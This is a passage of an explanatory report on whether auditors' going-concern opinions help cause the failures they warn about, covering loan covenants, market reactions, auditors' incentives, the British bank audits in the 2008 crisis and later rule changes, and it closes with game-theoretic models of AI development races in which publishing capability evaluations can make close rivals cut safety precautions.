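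The breach also changes the accounts. *Private Lenders' Demand for Audit* (Baylis, Burnap and colleagues, 2017) explains that American rules generally require a company that has breached a covenant to reclassify the loan as current debt, meaning debt due within a year. A supplier who then sees $40 million due soon on the balance sheet, and $2 million to pay it with, may ask for cash on delivery.

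Lenders want such clauses so they can step in while there is still something to recover. Baylis and colleagues describe a dispute over a credit facility of more than $525 million for Hicks Sports. The lenders had required a clean audit report and a letter confirming that the company was keeping its financial covenants. After Hicks Sports defaulted, one lender, GSP Finance, sued the auditor, KPMG, over both documents. GSP argued that the company had already exceeded its debt limit and that lenders could have acted sooner and lost less.

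Loan clauses that forbid a going-concern report tend to fall on the companies least able to cope with a default. Menon and Williams (2016), in *Audit Report Restrictions in Debt Covenants*, found that lenders were more likely to include these clauses when the borrower was a poor credit risk or the loan was long.

Many loan agreements excuse some going-concern warnings. The sample clause from Handler and colleagues excuses a warning that results only from a loan falling due soon or from an expected breach of a financial covenant. Without such an exception, a company could default on one loan because its auditor doubted whether it could refinance another.

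Even when no exception applies, the lender may prefer not to call in the loan. *Qualified audit opinions and debt contracting* (2012), an earlier draft of Chen, He and colleagues' loan study, cites research finding that covenant breaches are common and that lenders most often respond by waiving the breach or renegotiating. Bloomberg Law's *GoPro Warns of Going-Concern Risk Amid AI-Fueled Memory Crunch* (2026) reports that the camera maker had obtained waivers for covenant breaches before it warned in June 2026 that it might not survive. It was still looking for money to avoid a default. In cases like this, the lender knows about the trouble well before the formal warning, which mainly affects everyone else.

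### Investors often sell before the opinion appears

Share prices start falling before the auditor's report comes out. Huang and Yu (2019), in *Does the market know?*, compared companies that were about to receive a going-concern opinion with matched companies in financial distress. The first group's shares performed 9.98 percent worse over the 30 days before the announcement. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, also increased their bets in the days before it.

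Huang and Yu found that public facts such as low profits, weak cash flow, a falling share price and late accounts helped to predict a going-concern opinion, so anyone who anticipated one did not necessarily have inside information.

Large investors start selling even earlier. Geiger and Kumas (2018), in *Anticipation and Reaction to Going Concern Modified Audit Opinions by Sophisticated Investors*, examined institutions' trades in 420 American companies that received their first going-concern opinion between 2002 and 2010. For each day, they subtracted the shares sold from the shares bought and divided by the total traded, then averaged the results by month. Buying and selling roughly balanced between nine and seven months before the opinion. Institutions then sold more than they bought from six months before the opinion until three months after it.

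But institutions also sell shares in distressed companies whose auditors issue no such opinion. When Geiger and Kumas used these companies as a comparison group, the extra selling began only two months before the opinion. Institutions that sold earlier may therefore have been responding more to the companies' general decline than to guesses about the auditor's opinion.

If the share price already reflects a warning before it is published, the announcement can do little new harm through the stock market. A company whose shares have collapsed already has trouble raising money by selling new ones, and the auditor's confirmation may make that only slightly harder.

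A going-concern opinion could do harm even if the share price doesn't move on the day it comes out. If investors expect a bank to cut off credit once the auditor's report appears, they will sell beforehand, and the price will fall because of an opinion the auditor hasn't yet published. The opinion could also put the company in default, because the loan clause applies whether or not anyone is surprised.

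### Separating the opinion from other bad news

*Measuring the market response to going concern modifications* (Myers, Shipman and colleagues, 2018) found that most going-concern opinions come out with the company's earnings, when investors may also learn of a large loss or a breached covenant. Attributing the whole fall in the share price to the auditor's opinion will therefore exaggerate its effect.

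To separate the effect of the auditor's opinion from that of the earnings news, Myers and colleagues studied companies that announced their earnings first and published the opinion later. If the opinion was important news, share prices should have dropped again when it came out, and earnings announcements that included an opinion should have caused much larger falls than those that did not. Both effects were statistically weak and much smaller than earlier research had suggested. Investors seemed to learn about bankruptcy risk from what managers disclosed with the earnings rather than from the opinion.

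They chose this comparison because matching companies on publicly available figures had failed. When they paired companies that received opinions with apparently similar ones that did not, about 9 percent of the first group went bankrupt, against 0.5 percent of the second. The first group was presumably already more distressed, although harm from the opinions could also explain some of the gap. Huang and Yu's matched companies may also have been unequally distressed, so the 10 percent difference in share performance before an opinion may partly reflect worse trouble at the companies that later received one.

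A company's own warning creates the same confusion. On November 9, 2026, shares in the oil producer Sable Offshore fell 60.5 percent after the company announced substantial doubt about its survival, according to Reuters' *Sable Offshore sinks to record low after warning of going-concern risk* (2026). The company also reported that it was short of cash because of disrupted sales to its main buyer, and that news alone gave investors good reason to sell.

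The timing of the opinion matters less when comparing one opinion with another. Menon and Williams (2010), in *Investor Reaction to Going Concern Audit Reports*, found that share prices fell further when the auditor cited trouble obtaining finance or when the opinion itself breached a loan covenant. This is consistent with investors worrying about what lenders would do next. But lenders tend to impose these covenants on weaker borrowers, so some of the extra fall in the covenant cases may reflect the companies' weakness.

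Geiger and Kumas found something similar when auditors cited both financing problems and poor financial performance, as they did for 154 of the 420 companies. Institutions sold shares in these companies about as fast as shares in the others before the opinion, but faster in the two months after it. They had apparently foreseen trouble but not how serious the auditor would judge it to be.

Gutierrez and colleagues used American data from 1996 to 2015 to test whether going-concern opinions improve predictions of default. Opinions alone predicted defaults about as well as a model based on financial ratios. Adding opinions to a model that already included ratios and market data helped it correctly predict 4.4 percent more defaults (about 104 for every 100 it caught before) without raising more false alarms.

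So auditors' opinions contain some information that the market lacks, but not much. This doesn't limit the size of the inducement effect, because an opinion might push a company into default that the model had already classed as a likely default, and the prediction would not improve.

### Japan's two-stage warning

A going-concern warning could prevent the failure it warns about if it prompts managers to repair the company in time. A milder, earlier warning seems more likely to do this, because it leaves managers more time and gives lenders less reason to panic.

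Japan introduced such a warning in 2009. Since 2003, companies there had disclosed serious doubts about their survival in the notes to their accounts, which auditors then reviewed. During the financial crisis, the number of companies with such notes rose from 128 in 2006 to 297 in 2008, according to *Announcements of Going-Concern Problems Among Japanese Firms* (Garza-Gomez, Okumura and Salazar, 2020). One criticism was that auditors thought the rules required a note as soon as trouble appeared, even if managers had a workable plan.

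The reform split the disclosure in two. If a company has serious problems but its plans should resolve them, it discloses this only in management's discussion of the business in the annual report. If major uncertainty remains despite the plans, the company must also disclose it in the notes to its accounts, and the auditor must draw attention to it in the audit report. Since the end of 2016, American companies have similarly had to disclose doubts that management's plans have resolved, but in the notes.

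Enomoto and Asano studied what happened to investment after these disclosures at listed Japanese companies that had a loss or negative operating cash flow. Their data cover 2010 to 2020 and include 219 first disclosures of the milder kind and 31 of the severe kind. They measured investment as spending on fixed assets, subsidiaries and research, minus money from asset sales, relative to total assets.

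In the year after a mild warning, investment as a share of assets was 1.7 percentage points lower than at distressed companies without a warning, after adjusting for size, debt, cash and other differences. After a severe warning, it was 3.3 points lower. Both gaps are large, because the average distressed company in the sample invested only about 4.2 percent of its assets. The difference between the two kinds of warning was not statistically significant. Enomoto and Asano suggest that lenders and others do not clearly distinguish between them, but with only 31 severe cases, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

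Even the mild warning preceded a sharp cut in investment. Enomoto and Asano call this underinvestment, which implies harm, but a company running out of money may be wise to postpone a new factory. Some of the decline had also started by the year of the disclosure. When the researchers matched companies one to one, only the fall in spending on fixed assets remained significant.

Enomoto and Asano's findings on banks suggest that companies cut investment partly because they lacked finance. When a company and a bank owned shares in each other, investment fell by only about 0.7 points after a warning, compared with 2.6 points at other companies. A bank that knows a company well learns less from a public warning and may keep lending. If managers had cut investment only because it was a sensible way to repair the company, ties to a bank should have made less difference. But banks may also tend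 to hold shares in sounder companies, which could explain the smaller fall, and the result was weaker under other statistical methods.

The older Japanese system gives better evidence on whether managers repair a company after a warning, because the 2003 rules required them to present a restructuring plan with it. Saruyama and Xu (2019), in *Going Concern Notes, Downsizing, and Exit*, found that companies with going-concern notes cut their assets, debts and workforces more aggressively than other companies in serious distress. The survivors generated more sales from each yen of assets, but their profits stayed low for a long time. Companies with a note were also more likely to go bankrupt in the following year.

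A warning that comes with a compulsory plan seems to make managers act, though companies close to collapse might have made the same cuts anyway. It is unclear whether acting saves companies, because those that had to publish notes were in worse trouble to start with.

Evidence from the Japanese reform has not settled the question either. Enomoto and Asano had no data from before 2009 and studied investment rather than survival. A better test would compare the survival of companies that gave the mild warning with that of equally troubled companies just below the threshold for giving one. Until someone does this, the idea that early warnings are self-defeating remains plausible but unproven.

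The American loan clause can also make managers act sooner. Handler and colleagues point out that an opinion that puts a borrower in default may force it to negotiate with its lenders earlier than it would have chosen. They also describe borrowers that delay their accounts, or even change their financial year, to put off the default. These delays use up the time that an early warning was supposed to give them.

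### When an opinion has a large effect

A going-concern opinion probably does the most damage when it gives lenders new information. Bloomberg Law's *Brightline Florida Warns of Likely Insolvency in Financial Audit* (2026) reports that the auditors of Brightline, a Florida passenger railroad, published their going-concern doubts in 2026, a few weeks after the company began negotiating with creditors over $5.5 billion of debt. Those creditors would already have known that the company was in trouble, but a supplier outside the negotiations might have learned more from the opinion.

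Readers also have to believe the auditor. Geiger and Kumas found that institutions sold more heavily when the auditor was one of the four largest accounting firms, perhaps because they trusted those firms' judgement more. Lenders seem to care less about the auditor's name. In their 2012 draft, Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in loan terms between companies with modified reports from large auditors and those with modified reports from small ones.

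Loan contracts can make a going-concern opinion harmful even when it is neither surprising nor especially persuasive. The danger is greatest when no exception in the contract applies, the company relies on its credit line to pay everyday bills, and many lenders must agree to a waiver. A single bank with a long relationship with the company can waive a breach over a weekend, but a large group of lenders may take longer, and some of them may prefer to be repaid at once.

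Most companies that receive an opinion are not in that position, so the average inducement effect in the American data could reflect almost no effect at most companies and a decisive effect at a few. That average may be anywhere from a fraction of a percentage point to several points.

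## Why auditors avoid issuing going-concern opinions

Many companies go bankrupt without a warning from their auditor, and researchers have long suspected that some auditors hold back on purpose. An auditor may fear pushing the client into bankruptcy or losing the client to another firm. Fear of lawsuits gives auditors a reason to warn, because investors who lose money may sue an auditor who stayed silent. There is good evidence that clients leave auditors who warn, but it is harder to show that auditors stay silent to keep clients or to protect them from bankruptcy.

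### Misses and false alarms

Auditors can miss a bankruptcy by not issuing a going-concern opinion beforehand, or raise a false alarm by issuing one to a company that survives. In the American data for 2000–2014 from Papakostas and colleagues, auditors missed 46 percent of bankruptcies, and 82 percent of their going-concern opinions were false alarms. *There's No Place Like Home* (Blay, Moon and Paterson, 2016) cites older American studies with similar results, in which auditors missed about half of all bankruptcies and about 90 percent of companies that received a going-concern opinion did not file for bankruptcy within a year.

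The false-alarm rate is even higher in the Netherlands, where most audited companies are small or medium-sized. Bosman estimated in *Accountability under pressure* that over 99 percent of companies given a going-concern opinion between 2012 and 2020 did not go bankrupt within twelve months of the date of their accounts, and 92 percent did not within three years. The twelve-month figure is so high partly because auditors finish their reports months after the date of the accounts, when much of the period has already passed. Bosman also notes that a company may avoid bankruptcy by restructuring or refinancing, in which case the auditor's doubt was probably reasonable and "false alarm" is a harsh term for it.

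A high rate of missed bankruptcies does not prove that auditors are reluctant to warn. Suppose 9,800 companies each have a 1 percent risk of bankruptcy and another 200 each have a 50 percent risk. An auditor who knows these risks exactly and is not afraid to warn would warn about the 200. About 100 of those would go bankrupt, but so would about 98 of the others, so the auditor would miss almost half of all bankruptcies.

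Sometimes a failing company publishes no audit report. Bosman identified 572 Dutch bankruptcies of companies that were legally required to have an audit. Only 12 percent of these companies filed audited accounts or an exemption on time in the year before bankruptcy. In only 39 cases did a company receive an audit report with no going-concern warning and then go bankrupt within a year of the date of its accounts. In most of the other cases, there was no public warning because the company had published nothing.

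The many false alarms are some evidence that auditors are not generally reluctant to issue going-concern opinions. If auditors warned only when bankruptcy was more likely than not, at least half of the companies they warned about should go bankrupt, but in the American data fewer than one in five did. Auditors could still be too timid with particular clients, such as the ones that pay best. Researchers can detect this only by comparing similar companies whose auditors have different reasons to stay silent.

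### What an opinion costs the auditor

An invented example shows how the motives combine. An auditor expects to earn $1 million in future fees from a struggling client. If the auditor stays silent, the client has a 10 percent chance of going bankrupt, which would cost the auditor those fees and $5 million in lawsuits. If the auditor issues a going-concern opinion, the risk of bankruptcy rises to 14 percent, but nobody sues. If the client survives after the opinion, it has a 50 percent chance of switching auditors.

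expected cost of silence = 10% × ($5 million + $1 million) = $600,000

expected cost of an opinion = 14% × $1 million + 86% × 50% × $1 million = $570,000

Here issuing the opinion costs slightly less than staying silent. If the lawsuits cost $4 million instead of $5 million, silence would cost $500,000 and the auditor would do better not to issue the opinion.

The four-percentage-point increase in bankruptcy risk accounts for only $20,000 of the opinion's cost to the auditor, because a bankruptcy loses the auditor one client, which might have left anyway. The auditor therefore has little direct financial reason to worry about causing a bankruptcy, but may still worry a great deal about its effect on the client's employees.

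Managers who believe that a going-concern opinion could ruin the company also have a strong reason to look for an auditor who won't issue one. If the chance of losing a surviving client rose from 50 to 60 percent, the opinion would cost the auditor $656,000, which is again more than staying silent would cost.

Blay and colleagues point out that protecting future fees is a weak reason for auditors to stay silent about a client close to failure, because that client is unlikely to pay much in future whatever the auditor writes. The fee motive should be strongest for troubled companies that will probably survive. Silence about those companies usually isn't counted as a miss, because most of them don't fail.

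### Belgian clients and the end of the audit contract

Researchers can study the threat of dismissal in Belgium, where the law requires companies to engage their auditors for three years at a time. A client angered by an opinion in the first year must keep the same auditor for two more, but in the third year it can threaten to leave within months.

In *Going-concern opinions, auditor switching, and the self-fulfilling prophecy effect*, Vanstraelen found that clients were four times as likely to change auditors at the end of a three-year term if they had received a going-concern opinion in the final year rather than in the first two. Punishment may not explain the whole gap, since a company that received its opinion in the first year and still exists at the end of the third may have recovered and may no longer mind. But the gap is large, and it fits the idea that companies remember a recent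 opinion when they choose their next auditor.

The study shows that an auditor who warns in the third year runs a real risk of losing the client, but it is weaker evidence of how auditors respond to that risk. To show that they give in to it, a researcher would have to find that they issue fewer going-concern opinions in the third year than in the first two to companies in equally bad condition. An auditor might accept losing a client as a normal part of the job, especially if the client is small.

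### The auditor and the client in the laboratory

*Strategic Auditor Behavior and Going-Concern Decisions* (Matsumura, Subramanyam and Tucker, 1997) models the decision as a game between auditor and client, in which each side's best choice depends on what the other will do. In the model, clients are more willing to change auditors when the self-fulfilling effect is stronger and when a second auditor is more likely to reach a different judgement. The model also predicts that auditors issue fewer going-concern opinions when their forecasts of the client's survival are less reliable.

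The same three researchers then tested the model in an experiment, described in *Going-concern judgments* (Matsumura, Subramanyam and Tucker, 2003). Some participants played auditors and others played clients. The auditor told the client whether the business was likely to survive, and whether the report would be clean or contain a going-concern opinion. The client could then accept the report or try to avoid the opinion by switching to another auditor. The researchers varied the self-fulfilling effect of an opinion and the accuracy of the auditor's forecast.

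As the model predicted, the self-fulfilling effect led auditors to issue fewer going-concern opinions and clients to switch auditors more often, particularly when the forecasts were inaccurate. This is the most direct evidence that auditors withhold opinions because of the consequences they might have, since the researchers controlled the effect themselves and private information could not distort the comparison.

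The model was less successful at predicting the effect of auditors' accuracy. It predicted that auditors who forecast poorly would issue more clean reports, but they did not. Instead, their clients switched auditors more often, perhaps reasoning that a second auditor with equally poor information might well reach a different view.

Several participants also settled on a fixed choice, apparently to avoid losses, seek risk or play against the other side. The researchers had considered altruism too, but it is not among the patterns they highlight. No employees could lose their jobs because of a choice made in the laboratory, so the experiment is better evidence about auditors who fear for their income than about auditors who feel responsible for a company.

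Stone (2011), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy's Effect on an Auditor's Issuance of a GCO*, collected auditors' reasons for issuing or withholding opinions from earlier research, the press and a panel of experts. Stone then sent a questionnaire to randomly selected accountants in Illinois and to auditing students at Eastern Illinois University to measure whether fear of a self-fulfilling prophecy plays a part in the decision. Shinde, Stone and Willems published the work as an article, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy's Effect on an Auditor's Issuance of a Going Concern Opinion*, in 2013. A survey can capture concern for the client, which a laboratory experiment can't, but what people say about their motives is weak evidence of what they do. Accountants may not want to admit that they would withhold an opinion the rules require, and most students have never had to decide.

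### Lawsuits over silence

Papakostas and colleagues argue that the risk of being sued leads auditors to issue going-concern opinions even when they expect the opinions to do harm. An auditor who gave a warning can tell a court that investors knew of the danger.

Mock trials suggest that this protection matters. Portland State University's *New Study Highlights Practical Implications of ASC 205-40 for Auditors* describes two experiments by Joel Owens and three co-authors, in which mock jurors judged an auditor who had given no going-concern opinion to a company that then failed. Jurors blamed the auditor more if the company's managers had publicly disclosed substantial doubt, because they thought the auditor should then have seen the failure coming. In a similar case, managers at the retailer Sears disclosed substantial doubt, but its auditor, Deloitte, issued a clean report. Sears later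 filed for bankruptcy.

The jurors blamed the auditor less if the audit report discussed the company's survival as a "critical audit matter", a passage about an especially difficult part of the audit. Auditors can therefore describe the problem and gain some protection in court without writing "substantial doubt", which could put the client in default on its loans. Readers learn more than from a clean report, but an auditor could also use the passage to avoid giving a warning that the evidence calls for.

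The law can also affect auditors indirectly, by changing what a company's directors must do. *Third-Party Consequences of Changes in Managerial Fiduciary Duties* looks at auditors' going-concern opinions when directors' legal duties change. Such a change wouldn't isolate the auditor's motives, even though it appeals to researchers because it comes from outside the company. Directors who owe more to lenders may run the company more cautiously, which would make failure less likely and opinions less necessary, but they may also put less pressure on the auditor to stay silent, which would make opinions more common.

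### British banks in the financial crisis

Fear of causing a failure should be strongest in banking, because a warning could start a run like the one in Merton's example. After the financial crisis, a committee of Britain's House of Lords (2011) held an inquiry into auditing. The accounting firm KPMG told it that a bank is a going concern only while people have confidence in it. If so, an auditor who publicly doubts a bank's survival could make it fail within days. The committee thought auditors might understandably hesitate to issue such a warning.

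Reluctance may not explain the clean reports from before the crisis, because the auditors may not have seen any danger. In January 2007, PwC finished its audit of the mortgage lender Northern Rock and found no going-concern problem. This astonished the committee, because Northern Rock was growing very fast and relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets. But the committee received no evidence that any of the four largest accounting firms had concerns about the banks at that point.

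On September 11, 2007, PwC reported concerns about Northern Rock to the bank regulator, the Financial Services Authority. Northern Rock asked the Bank of England for emergency support two days later.

The audits of the banks' 2007 accounts are a more plausible case of reluctance. By then banks were struggling to borrow in the markets, but their auditors gave no going-concern warnings. PwC told the inquiry that the other banks were still managing to fund themselves and that conditions seemed to be easing when they announced their results in February 2008. The committee rejected this and concluded that warnings were clearly justified in several cases. It inferred that fear of a run might explain why none appeared, but the firms maintained that they had not seen enough danger to justify a warning.

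A year later the danger was obvious. In November 2008, after the American bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the chairman of KPMG's British firm wrote to the finance minister. On December 16 the four firms met Lord Myners, the minister for financial services, at the Treasury. John Connolly, the head of Deloitte in Britain, told the inquiry that those present recognised that the banks would be going concerns only if the state supported them. He said the firms would have given a different opinion if they had concluded that the state would not support the banks.

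Myners said he reminded the auditors that the government would do whatever it thought necessary to keep the financial system stable. He repeated the commitment in a letter the next day, which also mentioned protecting depositors and taxpayers. The inquiry quotes no promise from the meeting or the letter to rescue a particular bank. Deloitte said it also considered the government's schemes to put capital into banks, lend to them and guarantee their debts. Myners offered to keep talking while the auditors completed their work, but they did not ask for another meeting.

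The banks published their 2008 accounts in early 2009, and the auditors signed them off. The press had reported the meeting in January. The Royal Bank of Scotland's accounts described at length the support it had received from central banks and the government, and its going-concern statement explicitly mentioned the government's help. A careful reader could therefore learn that the bank's survival depended on the state. The accounts presented this dependence as a reason for confidence, although an auditor could have cited it as a reason for doubt. The committee wrote that "some" of the banks' accounts acknowledged such dependence, which implies that others did not.

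The CFO's *Lords' committee slates auditing profession over banking crisis* (2011) defended the auditors on the grounds that governments did rescue banks across the developed world. The Lords committee answered that auditors should never take a rescue for granted or let it decide their judgement. Its chairman, MacGregor (2011), repeated the charge that the firms were complacent in *Poor performance in banking crisis weakens case for Big Four status quo*. But in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Auditors* (2012), one member of the Lords called the committee's criticism of the auditors unfair.

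The clean reports may have helped to keep depositors calm, so the rescues don't settle the argument. The auditors' judgement for 2008 seems defensible, since they asked the one party that could save the banks and got a broad written commitment, but it is harder to defend asking so late.

The committee proposed that auditors warn the regulator privately. A 1987 law had protected auditors who gave the regulator confidential information about a bank, and the two sides met regularly until the Financial Services Authority took over bank supervision in 1997. After that, the meetings almost stopped. In 2006 the authority did not meet the auditors of Northern Rock or HBOS, both of which later needed rescuing. In 2008, at the height of the crisis, it did not meet the auditor of the Royal Bank of Scotland. The committee wanted the law to require quarterly meetings for each bank whose failure could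 endanger the whole system.

A private warning avoids a run but leaves the bank's shareholders uninformed. One large shareholder, Hermes, told the inquiry that it would still welcome such meetings. Another proposal would have kept the warning public but made it milder. The Accountant, a trade magazine, reported that a British committee had suggested a "graduated ladder of concern", which would let an auditor express some doubt about a bank without triggering emergency action by the regulator. But depositors might run at even the mildest warning. Enomoto and Asano found that companies in Japan cut investment sharply even after the milder of two official warnings.

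### Making managers report first

In the United States, the first duty to warn falls on managers. In August 2014 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, issued ASU 2014-15. It requires managers to assess for every annual and interim report whether the company can stay in business, and to disclose substantial doubt. The rule took effect for financial years ending after December 15, 2016, according to Moss Adams' *An Overview of Key Considerations When Adopting the FASB's Going Concern ASU*. The auditor must still reach a separate conclusion under the auditing standard *AS 2415*.

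The change should make auditors less reluctant. If managers have already told lenders and investors about the danger, the auditor's opinion is less of a shock, and the client has less reason to fire the auditor for repeating it. Failing to warn also becomes riskier for auditors. In mock trials run by Owens and colleagues, jurors blamed auditors more under the new rule, even when managers had disclosed nothing, because auditors were now responsible for checking the managers' assessment. However, an opinion can still put a company in default on its loans, even if its managers have already announced the same doubt.

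Managers and auditors may also apply different thresholds. Under the rule, substantial doubt exists when a company will "probably" be unable to pay its debts as they fall due. According to Deloitte's *Heads Up — FASB issues ASU on going concern*, some auditors considered this a higher threshold than their own, which one academic study put at 50 to 70 percent. A company's managers could therefore honestly report no substantial doubt while its auditor had some, leaving the auditor to disclose it after all. The Journal of Accountancy warned that some organisations may avoid the duty entirely by not using standard American accounting rules.

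Auditors did issue more going-concern opinions after the change. Bakarich and Baranek (2020), in *Evidence on going concern reporting before and after ASU 2014–15*, compared audit reports on financially stressed American companies from the three years before and after the rule took effect. The share of companies receiving an opinion rose significantly, both among those that later went bankrupt and among those that did not.

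Bakarich and Baranek conclude that auditors became more cautious and more accurate. Auditors do seem to have become more cautious, but whether they became more accurate depends on what accuracy means. They missed fewer bankruptcies and raised more false alarms, which is what would happen if they had become more willing to warn about every struggling company, even if they were no better at telling which ones would fail.

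Stricter rules had a similar effect in Belgium. From 2000, Belgian auditors had to check clients against two legal and financial criteria that determine when directors must discuss the company's survival. *Rules Rather than Discretion in Audit Standards* found that auditors of private companies then missed fewer company failures, particularly smaller audit firms whose clients failed both criteria. False alarms rose, again mostly among companies that failed both.

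Issuing more going-concern opinions doesn't always reduce misses. Blay and colleagues studied 22,862 audit reports on financially distressed American companies from 2001 to 2011. Auditors outside the four largest firms were up to 6 percent more likely to issue a first going-concern opinion if such opinions had been common in their state the year before. This raised the rate of false alarms without reducing misses, and differences between the states' economies did not seem to explain it. The auditors had probably paid too much attention to what neighbouring auditors were doing. A rise in the number of opinions therefore doesn't prove that auditors have overcome a harmful reluctance to issue them.

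The American rule may have improved companies' financial reporting in general. Matkaluk (2023), in a dissertation, reasoned that managers who must look ahead every quarter will collect better information, and found that reporting quality rose after the change. But nobody has shown which of the auditors' fears the rule reduced. If auditors used to worry about being the first to break bad news, the extra going-concern opinions should be concentrated among companies whose managers had already disclosed doubt. If lawsuits were the main concern, opinions should also have become more common at other companies.

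### The revised international standard

The IAASB has also revised the international standard, ISA 570, in response to corporate failures that raised questions about what auditors were responsible for. The revised standard requires auditors to assess the risks to a company's survival more thoroughly and earlier in the audit, and to examine more closely how managers reached their conclusion.

The change most relevant to reluctant auditors applies to listed companies whose managers needed significant judgement to rule out a "material uncertainty" about the company's survival, the international equivalent of substantial doubt. According to an IAASB fact sheet, the new standard will require auditors to report more in these cases, even though no such uncertainty exists. Under such a rule, a clean report on a company that only just passed will look different from one on a financially healthy company.

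This could reduce auditors' reluctance, because they will no longer have to choose between saying nothing and giving a full warning. It could also increase their reluctance to give the full warning, because an auditor who would once have reported a material uncertainty may be tempted to call it a close call, which would probably alarm lenders less and be less likely to breach a loan agreement.

Researchers cannot yet tell which will happen. The IAASB's *ISA 570 (Revised 2024), Going Concern* applies to audits of financial periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026. For companies that use the calendar year, the first audit under the new rules will cover 2027, and the auditor's report will normally come out in early 2028.

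## Models of AI races in which rivals learn of each other's capabilities

The most important readers of a published finding about what an AI model can do may be the developer's competitors, who can respond by speeding up or slowing down. Economists and political scientists have modeled that choice. Their models can't predict what real companies will do, but they help show when publicity is dangerous, which is mostly when rivals are nearly level and a small lead decides who wins.

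### A race between two developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described the race in a simple form. Each team has a fixed capability, *x*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

score = *x* − *s*

The team with the higher score builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. The payoffs to each team are:

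| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| The team wins and its AI is safe | 1 |
| The rival wins and its AI is safe | 1 − *e* |
| Disaster, whoever wins | 0 |

Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that developer A has a capability of 0.9, developer B has 0.8, and enmity is 0.5. Each knows its own capability, but knows only that its rival's could be anything from 0 to 1. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its choice, each sets its safety as follows:

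safety = *x* ÷ (1 + *e*)

A chooses 0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 0.6 and B chooses about 0.53. A wins, with a 40 percent chance of disaster.

Now suppose an evaluator publishes both capabilities. If A keeps its safety at 0.6, its score is 0.3, and B can win with any safety level below 0.5. Winning that way is worth almost 0.5 to B, while letting A win is worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. B would therefore cut its precautions to overtake, so A has to cut its own until overtaking no longer pays:

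leader's safety = gap in capability ÷ *e* = 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2

At that level, B could win only by cutting its safety below 0.1, and winning that way is worth no more to B than letting A win. B gives up, but the chance of disaster has risen from 40 to 80 percent.

If B's capability is only 0.3, publication instead lowers the chance of disaster from 40 percent to zero. A can take full precautions, because B would need a safety level below 0.4 to beat A and prefers the payoff of 0.5 it gets if A succeeds safely.

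### Average risk with and without publicity

An evaluator who doesn't yet know how close the rivals are needs the average over all possible gaps. Armstrong and colleagues calculated it for capabilities spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability matters much more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | µ | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both are public |
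|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

In the table, publicity doubles the risk when µ is 3 but slightly reduces it when µ is 1. These results support a narrower version of Armstrong and colleagues' best-known conclusion, that information makes a race more dangerous.

When capabilities are secret, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. The chance that both teams are weak falls quickly as µ grows. When capabilities are public, any two teams with nearly equal capabilities take large risks, however strong they are, and the chance of a near-tie falls more slowly as µ grows.

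The safest case is the one in which teams don't know even their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues considered this fairly realistic in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Once a developer has tested its model, that case no longer applies, and the remaining choice is whether to keep the result secret or publish it.

### How much a small lead matters

In the model so far, the team with the higher score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. This gives nearly level rivals an enormous reward for cutting a few more corners. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck:

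chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × A's lead in score))

The parameter *m* is called decisiveness. When *m* is 0, A has a 50 percent chance of winning, whatever its lead. A lead of 0.1 gives A a 52 percent chance when *m* is 1, 65 percent when it is 6, and over 99 percent when it is 50.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compared the same three settings, in which states know no capabilities, only their own, or everyone's. They found that publicity leads rivals to take fewer risks when it shows that they are far apart, and more when it shows that they are close. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, secrecy was more dangerous than publicity until *m* reached about 6, and less dangerous above that.

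Luck changes the balance between openness and secrecy because it reduces risk-taking most among close rivals. They cut precautions because a small cut greatly improves their odds of winning, but it improves them much less when luck plays a larger part in the race. Under secrecy, a weak developer doesn't know how far behind it is, so it keeps taking risks even when luck matters more.

The threshold of 6 applies only to that example, and even there the harm from publicity is limited. In the extreme case where the smallest lead always wins, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49.5 percent for the same µ and enmity, whether capabilities are secret or public. But when µ is 3, publicity doubles the risk in that extreme case. An evaluator would therefore need to know both numbers, and nobody has measured either for AI.

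Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still searching for a working approach, and high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. They favour publicity early in a race and secrecy near the end. AI development has features of both stages, since developers can predictably get a better model by training a larger one but may also be overtaken by someone with a better idea.

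The paper illustrates the model with cases from the Cold War. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, publicly showing that it was slightly ahead. President Eisenhower gave the delayed American programme new priority, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. That fits the model but is weak evidence, because no one can say whether a rival would have raced if it had known.

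The missile race is harder to classify. In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a case of secrecy because the true numbers were hidden. But Khrushchev's boast was also an announcement, and it made the United States race instead of giving up, even though the country seemed to be far behind.

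Even truthful disclosure may not calm a rival that is far behind if enmity is high, because a government that regards the other side's victory as intolerable has little reason to relax on learning that it is losing. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe modelled when states deploy a technology before learning to make it safe. A trailing state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back unless it catches up with the leader. But when enmity is high, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of the model.

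### More rivals and more safety spending

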